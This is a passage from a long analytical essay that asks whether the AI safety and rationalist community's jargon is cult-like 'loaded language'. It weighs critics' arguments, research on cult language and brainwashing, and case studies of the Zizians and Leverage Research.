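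Müller and Spielkamp object especially to a calculation that longtermists use. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of saving ten trillion future people. Multiplying the two gives a hundred billion lives, about twelve times the number of people now alive, so the project seems to outweigh almost anything anyone could do for the living. They reply that the 1% is somebody's opinion about an event that has never happened, not a measured frequency like the share of coin tosses that come up heads. They add that the comparison leaves out values such as dignity, which nobody can sensibly multiply by ten trillion.

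This is a strong objection to relying on tiny probabilities, but it applies less well to most people who worry about AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that they generally expect very powerful AI within this century and think the danger is substantial. Brennan adds that longtermist philosophers usually treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction within ten years wouldn't need to count future generations to be alarmed.

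Müller and Spielkamp also say that talk of superintelligence makes it seem inevitable, so people discuss how to align it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. If the vocabulary regularly had this effect, it would meet the condition of closure. But Yudkowsky, who helped popularise much of the vocabulary, has spent years telling companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, so it is at least possible to use these words and still ask the question.

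Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), thinks the industry has been able to "set the terms of debate". He uses "terms" to mean the way people frame the subject, above all the assumption that those who build a technology must know best what it will do. He complains that journalists were too stunned by Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction to ask where it came from.

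### How many critics cite Lifton

Of these twelve critics (counting RationalWiki's editors as one, and Müller and Spielkamp as another), only Evans builds his case on Lifton, and he was writing about the enthusiasts. RationalWiki's editors, Internet of Bugs and Seymour argue about words at some length. Andreessen and Torres question "alignment". Marshall jokes that it must be a rough day for Descartes now that a group of bloggers owns the word "rationalism". Ball, Müller and Spielkamp mainly object to the framing of the debate, while Epstein, Duncan and Gyges mainly write about beliefs, rituals and personal connections.

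One LessWrong user summarised Lifton's criteria as a guide to recognising abusive groups and renamed "doctrine over person" as "map over the territory", after a phrase popular on the forum. Another user dismissed the summary as a set of outdated clichés.

The full charge of loaded language therefore combines claims made by different critics. Most of them make one or two of these claims, and some would probably reject the rest.

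### The argument in full

Put together in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rationalists and AI safety researchers use a dense vocabulary, much of which they coined themselves.
2. Many of the terms have conclusions built into them.
3. People who use the terms become less likely to question those conclusions.
4. Language that has this effect is a mark of totalist groups.
5. So the group that uses it is cult-like.
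6. So its claims about AI deserve less belief.

Hardly anyone disputes that the vocabulary is dense, at least on the forums. Some of the terms, such as "goals" and "grown", also suggest more than anyone has shown. Only evidence about people, from experiments on language and the history of particular terms, can settle whether those who use such terms then stop asking questions.

Even if all of that turned out to be true, inferring totalism from loaded language would need care. Lifton observed that totalist groups load their language, but it doesn't follow that groups with loaded language are usually totalist. Most burglars own gloves, yet owning gloves is very weak evidence that someone is a burglar.

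How well loaded language identifies totalist groups depends heavily on how the critic defines it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a thousand close-knit groups are totalist, and that all ten have a dense vocabulary of their own, as do half of the other 990. Then 505 groups have such a vocabulary, and only about 2% of them are totalist. Now suppose the critic looks instead for language that meets all five conditions in Lifton's passage, and that all ten totalist groups have it but only ten of the others do. A group with that kind of language has a 50% chance of being totalist. The stronger conclusion therefore needs evidence of all five conditions.

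"The group" in the fifth step is also ambiguous. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, several interviewees say that the Sequences "create the raw material for a cult", although the article notes that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running one. The interviewees' claim helps to explain splinter groups such as the Zizians, but it doesn't apply to everybody who publishes on AI safety.

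### Whether a cult can be right

Even if the first five steps had all succeeded and the rationalist community were a cult, its claims about AI could still be true. If cult members living below a dam reported a crack in it, somebody would still have to inspect the dam.

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and RationalWiki's editors praise Yudkowsky's essay on the subject. Several of the harshest critics avoid the mistake. Marshall, who abbreviates the three movements as ERL, writes that "we can’t go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". Andreessen says that identifying the people involved and impugning their motives isn't enough, and he goes on to discuss their arguments. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and believes both that Yudkowsky's circle is a sex cult and that Yudkowsky is one of the most powerful philosophers of the century.

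But a group's character can matter when it asks people to take its word for something. Anyone can examine an argument from stated premises, or repeat an experiment, without knowing who published it. However, nobody can reproduce Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction by calculation, so people who accept it are mostly relying on his judgement. If he belonged to a group that punished members for giving lower numbers, they would have good reason to rely on it less.

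Coxon's main claim was that his colleagues, the people building AI, "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Having worked with them, he is well placed to report what they believe. According to Duncan, Coxon gave up his shares in the company by resigning two months before they vested, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. Even Seymour, who thinks the warnings serve the industry's interests, doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. All this is evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't show that their warnings are correct.

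Agreement among friends is also weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. The business site Huxiu published a Chinese translation of Duncan's essay as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). According to the summary there, the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. If ten of them give similar odds of disaster after years of talking to one another, an outsider shouldn't treat those as ten independent opinions.

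Such warnings also come from outside the circle. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, made his career in universities and at Google. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He may have picked up some arguments that began among rationalists, but he was qualified to judge them for himself.

A warning's popularity is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of the number for Coxon's. Lichtenberg suggests that part of the difference may be explained by an "availability cascade", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a belief that comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning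 as easily as a false one.

Learning that a witness is unreliable should usually return a listener to what they believed before the witness spoke, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe the opposite. Someone who decided to ignore everything rationalists say about AI would still have to consider other researchers' views, the results of experiments on current systems and whether the arguments hold up. They would also have to be as suspicious of people with an interest in calling AI safe. Andreessen warns against "bootleggers" who support regulation because they stand to profit from it, but as a venture capitalist who invests in technology, he can profit from the absence of regulation.

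Some critics draw conclusions about who should hold power, which are easier to support than conclusions about whether the safety claims are true. Gyges writes, "These people shouldn’t make policy." Huxiu's summary ends by calling for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside supervision. These demands are sensible whenever a small circle of friends checks one another's work on something dangerous. Critics can justify them without showing that the circle is a cult, and these safeguards would matter most if its warnings were correct.

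### Labels for the people who warn

Critics have their own short, loaded labels for the people they criticise and for the systems those people worry about. These labels can be tested against the same five conditions. None of the four below meets the condition of constriction, because people who refuse to use them can easily say what they mean in other words, without penalty.

**"Cult"** can mean that a group has odd beliefs, holds ceremonies, admires its founder too much or abuses its members. People who apply the word to AI safety generally defend it as a plain description, and Andreessen supports it with a definition. But that definition covers beliefs about the future, while his comparison with Manson suggests murder. The word is strongly polarised, and few readers will separate the two meanings.

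Calling a group a cult can also shut down argument. When one rationalist published a long list of reasons why the community wasn't a cult, one reader replied that the author was protesting too much, and another said that this was the kind of thing a cult might do. At Hu's revolutionary university, a student's objection was likewise treated as evidence for the diagnosis. Unlike the student, the rationalist could answer back and did not have to fear a permanent file. In an earlier discussion, someone had suggested using "spiritual abuse" instead of "cult", because abuse comes in degrees and an accuser has to say what somebody did.

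"Doomer" has spread from forum arguments to headlines in the business press. It covers both Hinton, who puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, and Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is close to certain if companies continue. One forum user who prefers the word admitted that it was rude but said there was no good alternative. "AI safety" now includes many people with other concerns, and Yudkowsky's proposed replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. The user offered to switch as soon as the people concerned agreed on a name. That is a reasonable defence, and the user's willingness to let them choose is also a sign that the condition of ownership isn't met.

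Internet of Bugs comes closer to shutting down discussion by telling readers never to debate doomers, accelerationists or employees of AI companies. It says such people keep changing what their terms mean, and that asking them to define every ambiguous word after every sentence would take too long. Asking them to define only the two or three words the argument depends on would be quicker and would still allow debate.

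"TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements. Brennan accepts that it can be useful. An outsider to Silicon Valley may notice that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the future, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, even though they quarrel constantly. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to settle space or live forever.

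The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the acronym TESCREAL was "highly polemical" and ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that this was in the eye of the beholder, and that people had good reason to be upset about such a dangerous and often racist movement. Torres also has some control over what the term means, and now counts effective accelerationism as part of the bundle although the acronym has no letter for it. But the term has a published definition, which Brennan was able to dispute point by point in a magazine. It is fair to use the term to start an argument, but not to dismiss a specific claim about AI by replying "That's just TESCREAL".

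**"Stochastic parrot"** refers to AI systems rather than to people, but sceptics often use it to dismiss those who worry about what the systems might do. It comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, who used it for a language model that strings words together according to probabilities learned from its training text, without reference to meaning. Its defenders can fairly say that this is a definition and that it corrects the habit of treating fluent text as proof of understanding. But the name also suggests mere repetition, because parrots repeat what they have heard. If a model finds an error in someone's tax return and the accountant replies that it is only a stochastic parrot, the reply may describe how the model learned to write, but the accountant still has to check the sum.

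## Does a group's special language stop its members thinking?

The argument against AI safety's vocabulary depends on its third step, that people who use certain terms become less likely to question the conclusions built into them. Most of the evidence on this comes from religious and political groups that controlled their members far more closely than any research field does. If special language stops people thinking anywhere, it should do so in those groups.

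But such groups rarely rely on language alone. A member who hears the same slogan every day may also be short of sleep, cut off from family and afraid of what happens to people who object. If that member stops asking questions, it is hard to say how much of the change the slogan caused.

### The case that it does

The social psychologist Alexandra Stein spent about ten years in a political cult in Minneapolis, according to Freedom of Mind, an organisation that Steven Hassan founded. Her critic Kristian Klippenstein (2020), in *Language Appropriation in New Religious Movements*, quotes her as calling the language of such groups "dreary" and "devoid of content", so vague that it can stand for anything. She thinks it overwhelms members' critical thinking and describes their lives in terms that bear no real resemblance to their experience.

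Even so, Stein's *Terror, Love and Brainwashing* gives language a secondary role. It starts from attachment, the bond that makes a frightened child run to a parent. In this theory, a leader cuts followers off from everyone else they trust and frightens them, leaving the group as the only place to turn for comfort. They can then no longer act in their own interests. On this account, a member might lose the ability to judge the group even if it used ordinary words.

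Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), also gives language a modest role. His BITE model sorts a group's methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Loaded language is one item under "thought", and the other headings cover things like where members live, what they may read and how the group makes them feel guilty. Hassan doesn't require a group to show every item. He asks whether the methods together make people dependent and obedient, so a group could count as controlling on his model with hardly any jargon.

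Hassan says that Lifton's 1961 book played an important part in his deprogramming in 1976. The book gave him a new way to describe what had happened to him, which suggests that words can help people leave a group as well as keep them in it. But deprogramming also separated him from the other members, and his story can't show whether the new language or the separation mattered more.

The writer Amanda Montell gives language a much more central role, arguing in her 2021 book *Cultish* that it is the key to creating intense ideology and a sense of "us" and "them". In CIIS's *Amanda Montell*, an interview about the book, she traces her interest to her father, whose own father made him move to Synanon as a teenager in 1969. Synanon was a Californian drug rehabilitation programme that had turned into a commune. Its members had to shave their heads, and every night they sat in circles and viciously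 criticised one another for hours.

A Synanon member who asked why children couldn't go to outside schools might be told to "act as if", meaning to behave as though they believed in the policy until they did. The phrase turned a doubt about a rule into a task for the doubter, which is closure in Lifton's sense. Yet people give much the same advice to nervous public speakers, and it often helps them. At Synanon, the rule stayed in force whatever the doubter concluded, and the people the question might have annoyed would all be in the circle that night.

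Montell accepts this, and told her interviewer that language only has power within a context and that hearing such a phrase once is no cause for alarm. She also calls brainwashing a metaphor and "not a real or testable phenomenon". Her father became a research scientist, and she describes both her parents as professional questioners. Several years of hearing "act as if" evidently didn't put him off asking questions, though the case of one teenager who never wanted to join proves little.

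### Whether the words are empty

Klippenstein thinks Stein and many earlier critics share a bad reading habit, which he calls a "hermeneutic of meaninglessness". They assume that a group's texts exist to confuse people and have no content worth interpreting. He finds the habit in Christian writers of the 1960s and 1970s, in the deprogrammer Ted Patrick and, to some extent, in Lifton. The assumption is convenient because it lets outsiders blame a text they can't follow.

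To test it, he studied what the leaders of four groups had said and written. For Scientology, he used L. Ron Hubbard's many works on language. For the other three, he chose insulting words related to each group's main concerns and traced their use in recordings of Jim Jones's sermons to Peoples Temple, David Berg's letters to the Children of God, and the newspaper of the Jesus People, a Christian movement within the counterculture. Most of this material dates from 1969 to 1978.

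Jones redefined a racial slur to mean people who had been cheated, so that black and white members could both claim it. Berg turned "hooker" into a title of honour for women who used sex to win converts. The Jesus People called themselves "freaks", but they were less at odds with the rest of society and changed the word less. Klippenstein concludes that members used these altered words to define themselves, answer the group's critics and mark the boundary with outsiders. This worked only because members remembered the old insult as well as the new meaning.

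He also objects that Stein assumes that each experience has one correct word, and that an outsider can know a member's life well enough to say the group has misdescribed it. The objection goes too far, because we don't need a theory of correct words to see that "voluntary gift" is a bad name for money that members must hand over.

Klippenstein's examples refute the claim that the language is empty, but a meaningful phrase can still end a discussion, as "bourgeois mentality" did in China. Berg's use of "hooker" may have done the same. Klippenstein notes that the word honoured women in the group while encouraging them to take risks that included rape, which Berg discussed in several letters. A woman who disliked the practice could hardly protest that it was turning her into a hooker, because the group already said so and called it holy.

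Klippenstein's evidence doesn't settle whether any woman felt silenced in this way. He studied what leaders told their followers, and he acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of whether the followers adopted the new meanings. He also acknowledges that the language could hide inequality. Everyone in Peoples Temple supposedly shared Jones's word equally, but a small and mostly white leadership benefited from the work of a mostly black membership.

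Scientology suggests that a group's special language can be dangerous without being vague. Hubbard began most of his books by warning readers never to go past a word they did not fully understand. Readers who ran into trouble had to go back, find the word and get it defined, and Scientology published its own dictionaries for this purpose. This would be good advice for a chemistry student, but it treats the reader's trouble as a problem of vocabulary and makes no allowance for someone who understands every word and thinks Hubbard is wrong.

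Hubbard also called people who altered his methods "squirrels", and in 1971 he wrote a policy on how to make propaganda by redefining words. His terms were precise, and he controlled what they meant. So a published glossary, in Scientology or in AI safety, doesn't show that people are free to dispute the definitions.

### Languages of resistance

Klippenstein borrowed part of his approach from the linguist M. A. K. Halliday's *Anti-Languages* (1976). Halliday used the term "anti-language" for the special speech of a group that sets itself up inside a larger society as a conscious alternative to it. He drew on other people's accounts of vagabonds in Elizabethan England, criminals in Calcutta and inmates of Polish prisons, and warned that most of the evidence was on the level of travellers' tales.

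An anti-language keeps the grammar of the ordinary language but has new words for whatever matters most to the group, often far more than anyone needs. Bhaktiprasad Mallik, who studied the Calcutta underworld, recorded 41 words for the police and 21 for a bomb, which is almost the opposite of compression. He also asked 400 criminals and others on the margins of society why they used the language. Of the 385 who replied, 158 mentioned secrecy and 132 said the language was forceful or artful.

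Halliday thought both answers were true but incomplete, and he found a better one in Polish prisons. Inmates there divided themselves into "people" and "suckers", and the people had power over the suckers. A prisoner could become a sucker by selling the secret language to the police or by refusing to learn it. Halliday, following the sociologist Adam Podgórecki, believed this system helped inmates keep an identity in a place that treated them as things.

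The prisoners' language therefore protected them from the guards and helped some of them bully the others. It marked membership very effectively, and prisoners who refused to use it were punished. None of this shows that the prisoners thought less clearly. Halliday points out, in a passage Klippenstein quotes, that an anti-language is nobody's mother tongue. The prisoners could still think in ordinary Polish, even if they had to be careful what they said aloud.

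### Whether outsiders can recognise it

In *Terms of use and abuse*, the linguist Annabelle Mooney (2001) examined whether some groups have a special way of using language to capture minds. She chose three texts that could help to recruit people: a speech in which Hubbard tells his life story, a Jehovah's Witness publication about the Bible, and a letter in which Berg attacks the theory of evolution. She analysed them under the five headings of classical rhetoric: the choice of arguments, their arrangement, the style, the delivery and what the audience takes away. She then compared them with material from opponents of cults and from corporate recruiters, including the consulting firm McKinsey.

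Mooney found no distinctive "cult" language. Berg's letter has plenty of polarity, since it makes readers choose between God's book and "what some liar says". But Mooney argues that reputable groups recruit with similar techniques, and her 2005 book, *The Rhetoric of Religious ‘Cults’*, ends with a chapter called "McKinsey as Cult?" She also argues that people apply the word "cult" mainly to groups whose values conflict with society's, though she accepts that some groups harm their members.

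An earlier doctoral thesis, by Carl Cates in 1994, had reached the opposite conclusion. Cates compared the language of the Boston Church and the International Church of Christ with that of other groups, coding it sentence by sentence, and concluded that it was distinctive. Mooney objects that he assumed what a cult sounds like, because he searched for emotional language and for references to the group and its leader.

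Mooney's own choice of texts caused a similar problem. The 2005 book replaced Berg's letter with a sort of constitution for the same movement. In a review of the book, Forester (2007) points out that recruiting material leaves out whatever might put recruits off. Hubbard's speech doesn't mention that members will have to accept that they are "thetans" who have lived in other bodies, or that they will pay for each session of "clearing". Forester also thinks Mooney's definition of a cult is too mild, because it includes distinguishing between "us" and "them" but not demonising everyone outside. He writes that he is a proud fan of the University of Florida's teams but doesn't believe that every Florida State fan is evil.

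Klippenstein adds that Mooney chose recruiting texts because they assume little specialised knowledge. She therefore studied the texts in which each group used its own vocabulary least. Her work is good evidence that nobody can identify a dangerous group from its recruiting texts, but we can learn little from it about someone who has used the group's vocabulary for five years.

### The dispute over brainwashing

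An older argument about whether groups can overpower people's judgement at all underlies the one about language. In the 1980s the American Psychological Association asked the psychologist Margaret Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. One of the association's boards rejected the task force's report in May 1987, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach.

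The board rejected a particular report but said it didn't have enough information to take a position on brainwashing. People who think brainwashing is a myth often present that rejection as the profession's verdict. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe later sued the association, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them, and the courts dismissed their claims.

The best-known evidence against brainwashing comes from *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics. She followed about a thousand people who had attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. If the workshops could overwhelm anyone's judgement, she reasoned, many more people should have joined and stayed.

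Her figures are hard to reconcile with the idea of an irresistible technique, but they are weaker evidence about vocabulary. A visitor who first heard a Church term such as "Inner and Outer Quadruple Bases" on Saturday had hardly had time to come to depend on it for thinking by Sunday.

Defenders of the concept, including the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, answered that brainwashing was meant to explain why members who want to leave find it so hard, not why people join. On that view, Barker's count of the people who turned the Church down is irrelevant, but her finding that most recruits soon left is still relevant. A defender can say that the methods worked on the few who stayed, but nobody can check this without predicting beforehand who those few will be.

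Lifton never claimed that the process was irresistible. In a 1987 essay, part of which Hassan has reposted as *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*, he writes that "none of these processes is airtight", that members have doubts and leave, and that many groups have more trouble keeping members than raising money. He also gives a reason why people might like loaded language. When a single set of principles seems to answer every question in a complicated young life, a person can feel that they have found the truth. Such a person may have stopped asking questions because they are satisfied rather than because anything prevents them.

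### Attempts to measure it

Several researchers have tried to turn lists of warning signs into measures. In 1994 William Chambers and colleagues published a scale of psychological abuse in groups, based on answers from 308 former members of 101 groups. They grouped its 28 questions under compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency, with no separate heading for vocabulary.

A more recent attempt comes from Clearer Thinking, a website that offers free tools for better reasoning. Its online questionnaire asks people to rate a group of their choice on 15 criteria and then say how much of a cult they think it is. Travis M.'s *What makes something a cult?* reports data from 1,528 people who completed it. The main analysis uses only those who rated a group they belonged to or had left.

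Special language isn't among the survey's 15 criteria. That doesn't prove that language is unimportant, because nobody asked about it. Even without it, the criteria and whether the person was still a member together accounted for 63% of the variation in how cult-like people thought their groups were. The best single predictor was whether the group discouraged members from looking for outside information. When all the answers were analysed together, pressure to conform was the strongest predictor.

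Unusual predictions about the future were the weakest predictor, with a correlation of 0.36, and made no significant difference after controlling for the other answers. This slightly weakens Andreessen's case that AI safety is a cult, because he relies largely on what its members expect to happen.

The survey can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. It measured people's opinions of groups, not the harm the groups did. Each respondent also gave both sets of ratings, with the overall rating coming after 15 questions about the signs of a cult. A former member who was angry with a group might have given it higher scores on everything.

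### Separating the words from the setting

There is good evidence that language marks membership of a group. Jones's followers, Polish prisoners and Scientologists all showed that they belonged by using words as insiders did, and they sometimes suffered for getting them wrong. It is much harder to show that the words themselves damaged anyone's judgement, because the groups whose members seem to have lost their judgement also isolated and punished them.

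One of Lifton's examples suggests that being among other members mattered more than the vocabulary. He writes that when someone leaves a totalist environment, something of their earlier self returns. In one court case, this happened when a member moved to the other side of the table, away from the others. If the group's language had taken away the member's ability to think in other terms, changing seats shouldn't have restored it. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the story of Hu Wei-han, who could contradict every sentence of his life history once he had reached Hong Kong.

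Montell hears words like "actualize" and "frequencies" in spiritual circles, start-ups and SoulCycle's cycling studios, and some SoulCycle customers tell researchers that the studio is their church. But she sees little danger that a fitness fan will end up isolated on a commune. Some of her warning signs of a harmful group concern language, such as being unable to drop the jargon at the end of the day. Others are that the group takes up all of a person's time and tells them to cut off friends who criticise it.

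A better test would compare people who share a vocabulary but differ in how freely they can disagree or leave. None of these studies does that. Without such a test, a critic who thinks words like "alignment" and "takeoff" have impaired a researcher's judgement will learn more from seeing what happens when the researcher disagrees with colleagues than from counting how often the researcher uses those words. It would matter a great deal, for instance, whether the researcher's job or home depended on agreeing.

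## Splinter groups: the Zizians and Leverage Research

Two small groups, the Zizians and Leverage Research, are the best examples for critics who say that rationalist language harms people. Both coined many terms and both ended badly, the Zizians in a series of killings and Leverage amid rumours of demons. People who knew the groups have described how members used particular words, so Lifton's five conditions (compression, closure, polarity, ownership and constriction) can be checked against reported usage as well as definitions.

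### The Zizians and the courts

The Zizians are a loose circle of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer and blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work on AI risk and then fell out with the rationalist organisations there. They don't use the name or consider themselves a group with a leader. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others who had come in robes and masks to protest at a reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

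Six people have since died. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord to several members, survived a stabbing and shot dead one of the people involved. A few weeks later someone shot and killed another member's parents in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack, and three days later a border patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shoot-out in Vermont.

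Much of this is still before the courts. Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* reports that a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged the couple's daughter in June 2026, and that the authorities don't believe she acted alone. Federal prosecutors in Vermont are seeking the death penalty for a 22-year-old who has pleaded not guilty to charges over the agent's death. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent* (2026) reports her lawyer's complaint that he had waited 18 months for the evidence and received little of it. The trial over the first attack on Lind should begin in January 2027.

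The reported charges against LaSota concern guns, drugs and trespassing, not the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing firearms while a fugitive and will represent herself, as Fenton reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

### "Our word"

The name "Zizians" comes from a rationalist who published a warning about the group at zizians.info under the pseudonym Apollo Mojave. The warning, *The Zizians*, describes the 2019 protest but none of the killings. It includes a section headed "Jargon & Loaded Language", which applies Lifton's criterion by name.

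Mojave is not a neutral source. The site's stated purpose is to stop people joining the group, and Mojave calls Ziz a "master manipulator" on it. Some of the site's claims also rest on unnamed informants. Its most reliable evidence is the material Mojave copied from Ziz's own blog.

Many readers find that blog nearly impossible to follow. Ziz gives familiar words such as "good", "justice" and "alive" new meanings. She calls her enemies "vampires", the unenlightened majority "zombies", and well-meaning people who don't see things her way "single good".

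The term "single good" depends on Ziz's theory that everyone has two "cores", one in each half of the brain, each permanently either good or "nongood". By Mojave's account, about 95% of cores are nongood, about 5% of people have one good core, and one person in 400 is "double good". These numbers are inconsistent. If each core independently has a 5% chance of being good, one person in 400 will have two good cores (0.05 × 0.05), but nearly 10% will have exactly one. The error may be Mojave's, and it makes little practical difference because recruits couldn't count good cores themselves. They had to trust Ziz, who considered herself double good and told almost every recruit that they were single good.

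Ziz had once written that "good" lay outside any single person's values. Later she began to call her own values good. She claimed "good" as "our word" and wrote that if other people thought eating meat was acceptable and built that into the definition, "I won't let them claim this word".

Mojave reads this as Ziz declaring that she will fight any use of "good" that differs from hers. The passage is a little narrower. Ziz says she used to call herself a villain because she accepted other people's definition of "good", which she now rejects. Opponents of slavery also rejected a definition of "good" that could include slave-owners. The word "our" should worry a reader more, because it turns a moral argument about meat into a claim of ownership.

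Mojave thinks one of the jargon's two main functions is to separate the group from everyone else, since learning to read the blog takes a lot of effort and most people won't make it. This is plausible, but someone who works through hundreds of paragraphs about cores and vampires probably found the ideas attractive to begin with, so their later agreement with Ziz isn't good evidence that the jargon produced it.

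The other function is to change what people believe. Mojave argues that because the words carry Ziz's moral judgements, even someone who wants to argue with Ziz's followers has to repeat those judgements. It is awkward, for example, to defend someone labelled a "vampire". But Mojave's own page explains the theory of cores in a few paragraphs of ordinary English and then criticises it, so an outsider can evidently discuss these ideas without accepting Ziz's judgements, though a member might not be able to.

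The published evidence supports two of the five conditions well. "Single good" compresses a person's character, and any reason they might have for disagreeing with Ziz, into one unchangeable fact about their brain. "Vampire" and "zombie" are extremely polarised terms.

The evidence partly supports ownership. Ziz claimed the word "good" against outsiders, but Lifton was concerned with whether members could propose a different meaning. Mojave reports that newcomers usually had to become vegan to stay, which suggests that a follower who defended meat-eaters would not have lasted long. But this rule governed conduct, and Mojave records no dispute between members over a definition.

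No one has shown closure or constriction among the Zizians. Ziz might have answered an objection by saying that it came from the recruit's nongood half, as Hu Wei-han's classmates traced objections to bourgeois influences, but establishing closure would require accounts of actual conversations. Establishing constriction would require testimony from people who had lived with the vocabulary and could describe doing without it. Ozy Brennan, who interviewed ten people connected with various groups on the edge of the rationalist community for Asterisk in 2025, wrote that the Zizians had no former members and that current members tended to cut themselves off from old friends.

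### Connection Theory and its tools

Many more people witnessed what happened at Leverage Research. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded it in 2011, believing that the main obstacle to solving the world's problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour. Most of the staff lived together in an apartment building in Oakland and studied their own minds. In 2019 Anders restructured the organisation and almost everyone left. The fullest history is *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* by Laurenson, who is a close friend of one of the main sources but had the article professionally fact-checked.

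Anders's "Connection Theory" holds that people have certain basic goals and that everything they do serves those goals, given what they believe. Changing a habit therefore requires finding the beliefs behind it. The main tool was "charting", drawing boxes and arrows to show how a person's beliefs and actions were connected. Nevin Freeman, an early employee, charted the discomfort he felt walking past strangers. With a colleague's help, he traced it to a belief about how society decides that some people are creepy, and they discussed the belief until it seemed to change. He felt a wave of relaxation and was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards.

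These terms were technical in that they had definitions, but the staff had no good way to find out whether they were wrong. Anders once asked a colleague to imagine a pill that made him float off the ground for five minutes every time he took it. Nobody would need a controlled trial to believe in such a pill, and they concluded that researchers should look for effects that large. One employee charted the cluster headaches she had had since childhood, and they were still much better eight years later. With one patient and no comparison, this can't show that charting caused the improvement. Leverage's staff still defended the tools after the break-up, and said in *Why is Leverage working on psychology?* that academics could use them to make progress in the field.

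"Belief reporting" was riskier. A person formed a firm intention to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan gives the example of someone who belief-reported that they didn't love their partner. They might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that afternoon. This comes close to closing off thought, because people using the technique treated "I don't love him" as a finding, whereas in ordinary conversation a friend might ask whether something had happened that day. The example also fits Lifton's criterion of doctrine over person at least as well as his criterion about language.

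It is harder to identify a single owner of Leverage's ideas. Anders invented Connection Theory, but his staff combined it with other people's therapies and argued about the results. Several of them ran into areas of their minds where it seemed impossible to focus. Some called the boundary "the partition", after the divisions of a computer's hard drive, while others thought there were several partitions. One former employee called Leverage the most diverse place they had ever encountered. But a person who spent a couple of months there in 2014 described, in the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a dogmatic belief that human nature could be changed almost at will and a conviction that Connection Theory had "solved psychology".

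The best evidence of constriction in either group comes from Leverage, which lacked a technical term for emotion. Under a policy sometimes called "minimalism", the organisation made jargon official only when it seemed necessary, and most staff avoided borrowing terms from outside schools of thought to describe what they found in their minds. Connection Theory had no place for emotions. Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, told Laurenson that "emotion was taboo as a technical concept". According to some former members, people who lived, worked and slept with one another were trying to sort out their feelings without a basic shared language for them. They could still say "I'm sad", so the gap was in what counted as an explanation. That is still a real loss, and a critic who counted only coined terms would miss it.

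### How "demons" became real

In 2017 Leverage took up "bodywork", a kind of alternative medicine that uses touch, after a funder sent it a teacher. From this and similar practices, researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another through fleeting facial expressions and other signals that neither noticed. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time many became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. Brennan writes that even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs in demons and magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

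The metaphor had some basis, since people who share a house do catch one another's moods. But a demon, unlike a mood, has an identity and a purpose, and it can enter someone, stay there and perhaps obey the person who sent it. Anybody who used the word carelessly for long enough might start to believe they had observed these features too.

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, described where this could lead in an October 2021 essay. Laurenson quotes her saying she prayed for hours most nights, for months, to get rid of specific demons she thought she had picked up from colleagues. "If this sounds insane, it's because it was," she wrote, adding that she had experienced real effects. She feared "mental invasion" and later recognised many of her symptoms on a list of the after-effects of leaving a cult. Morris, in *Crying Through the Walls*, reads her report as evidence of something very like cult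 conditioning. Another former employee, Cathleen, replied to Curzi's essay that anyone seriously trying to understand the mind was likely to find very strange things.

Other testimony fits the idea that the word gained its power gradually. The person who visited in 2014 confirmed much of what Curzi wrote but had heard no talk of demons. By 2018, outsiders were gossiping about the group's talk of demons.

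"Demon" is the clearest case in either group of a term that changed how people understood their own experience. It led to a great deal of inquiry, all of it in the wrong direction, rather than ending inquiry as a thought-terminating cliché would. Someone who felt dread after a six-hour session with a colleague may have thought of possession before considering a more ordinary explanation, that people were exhausted and living with their colleagues.

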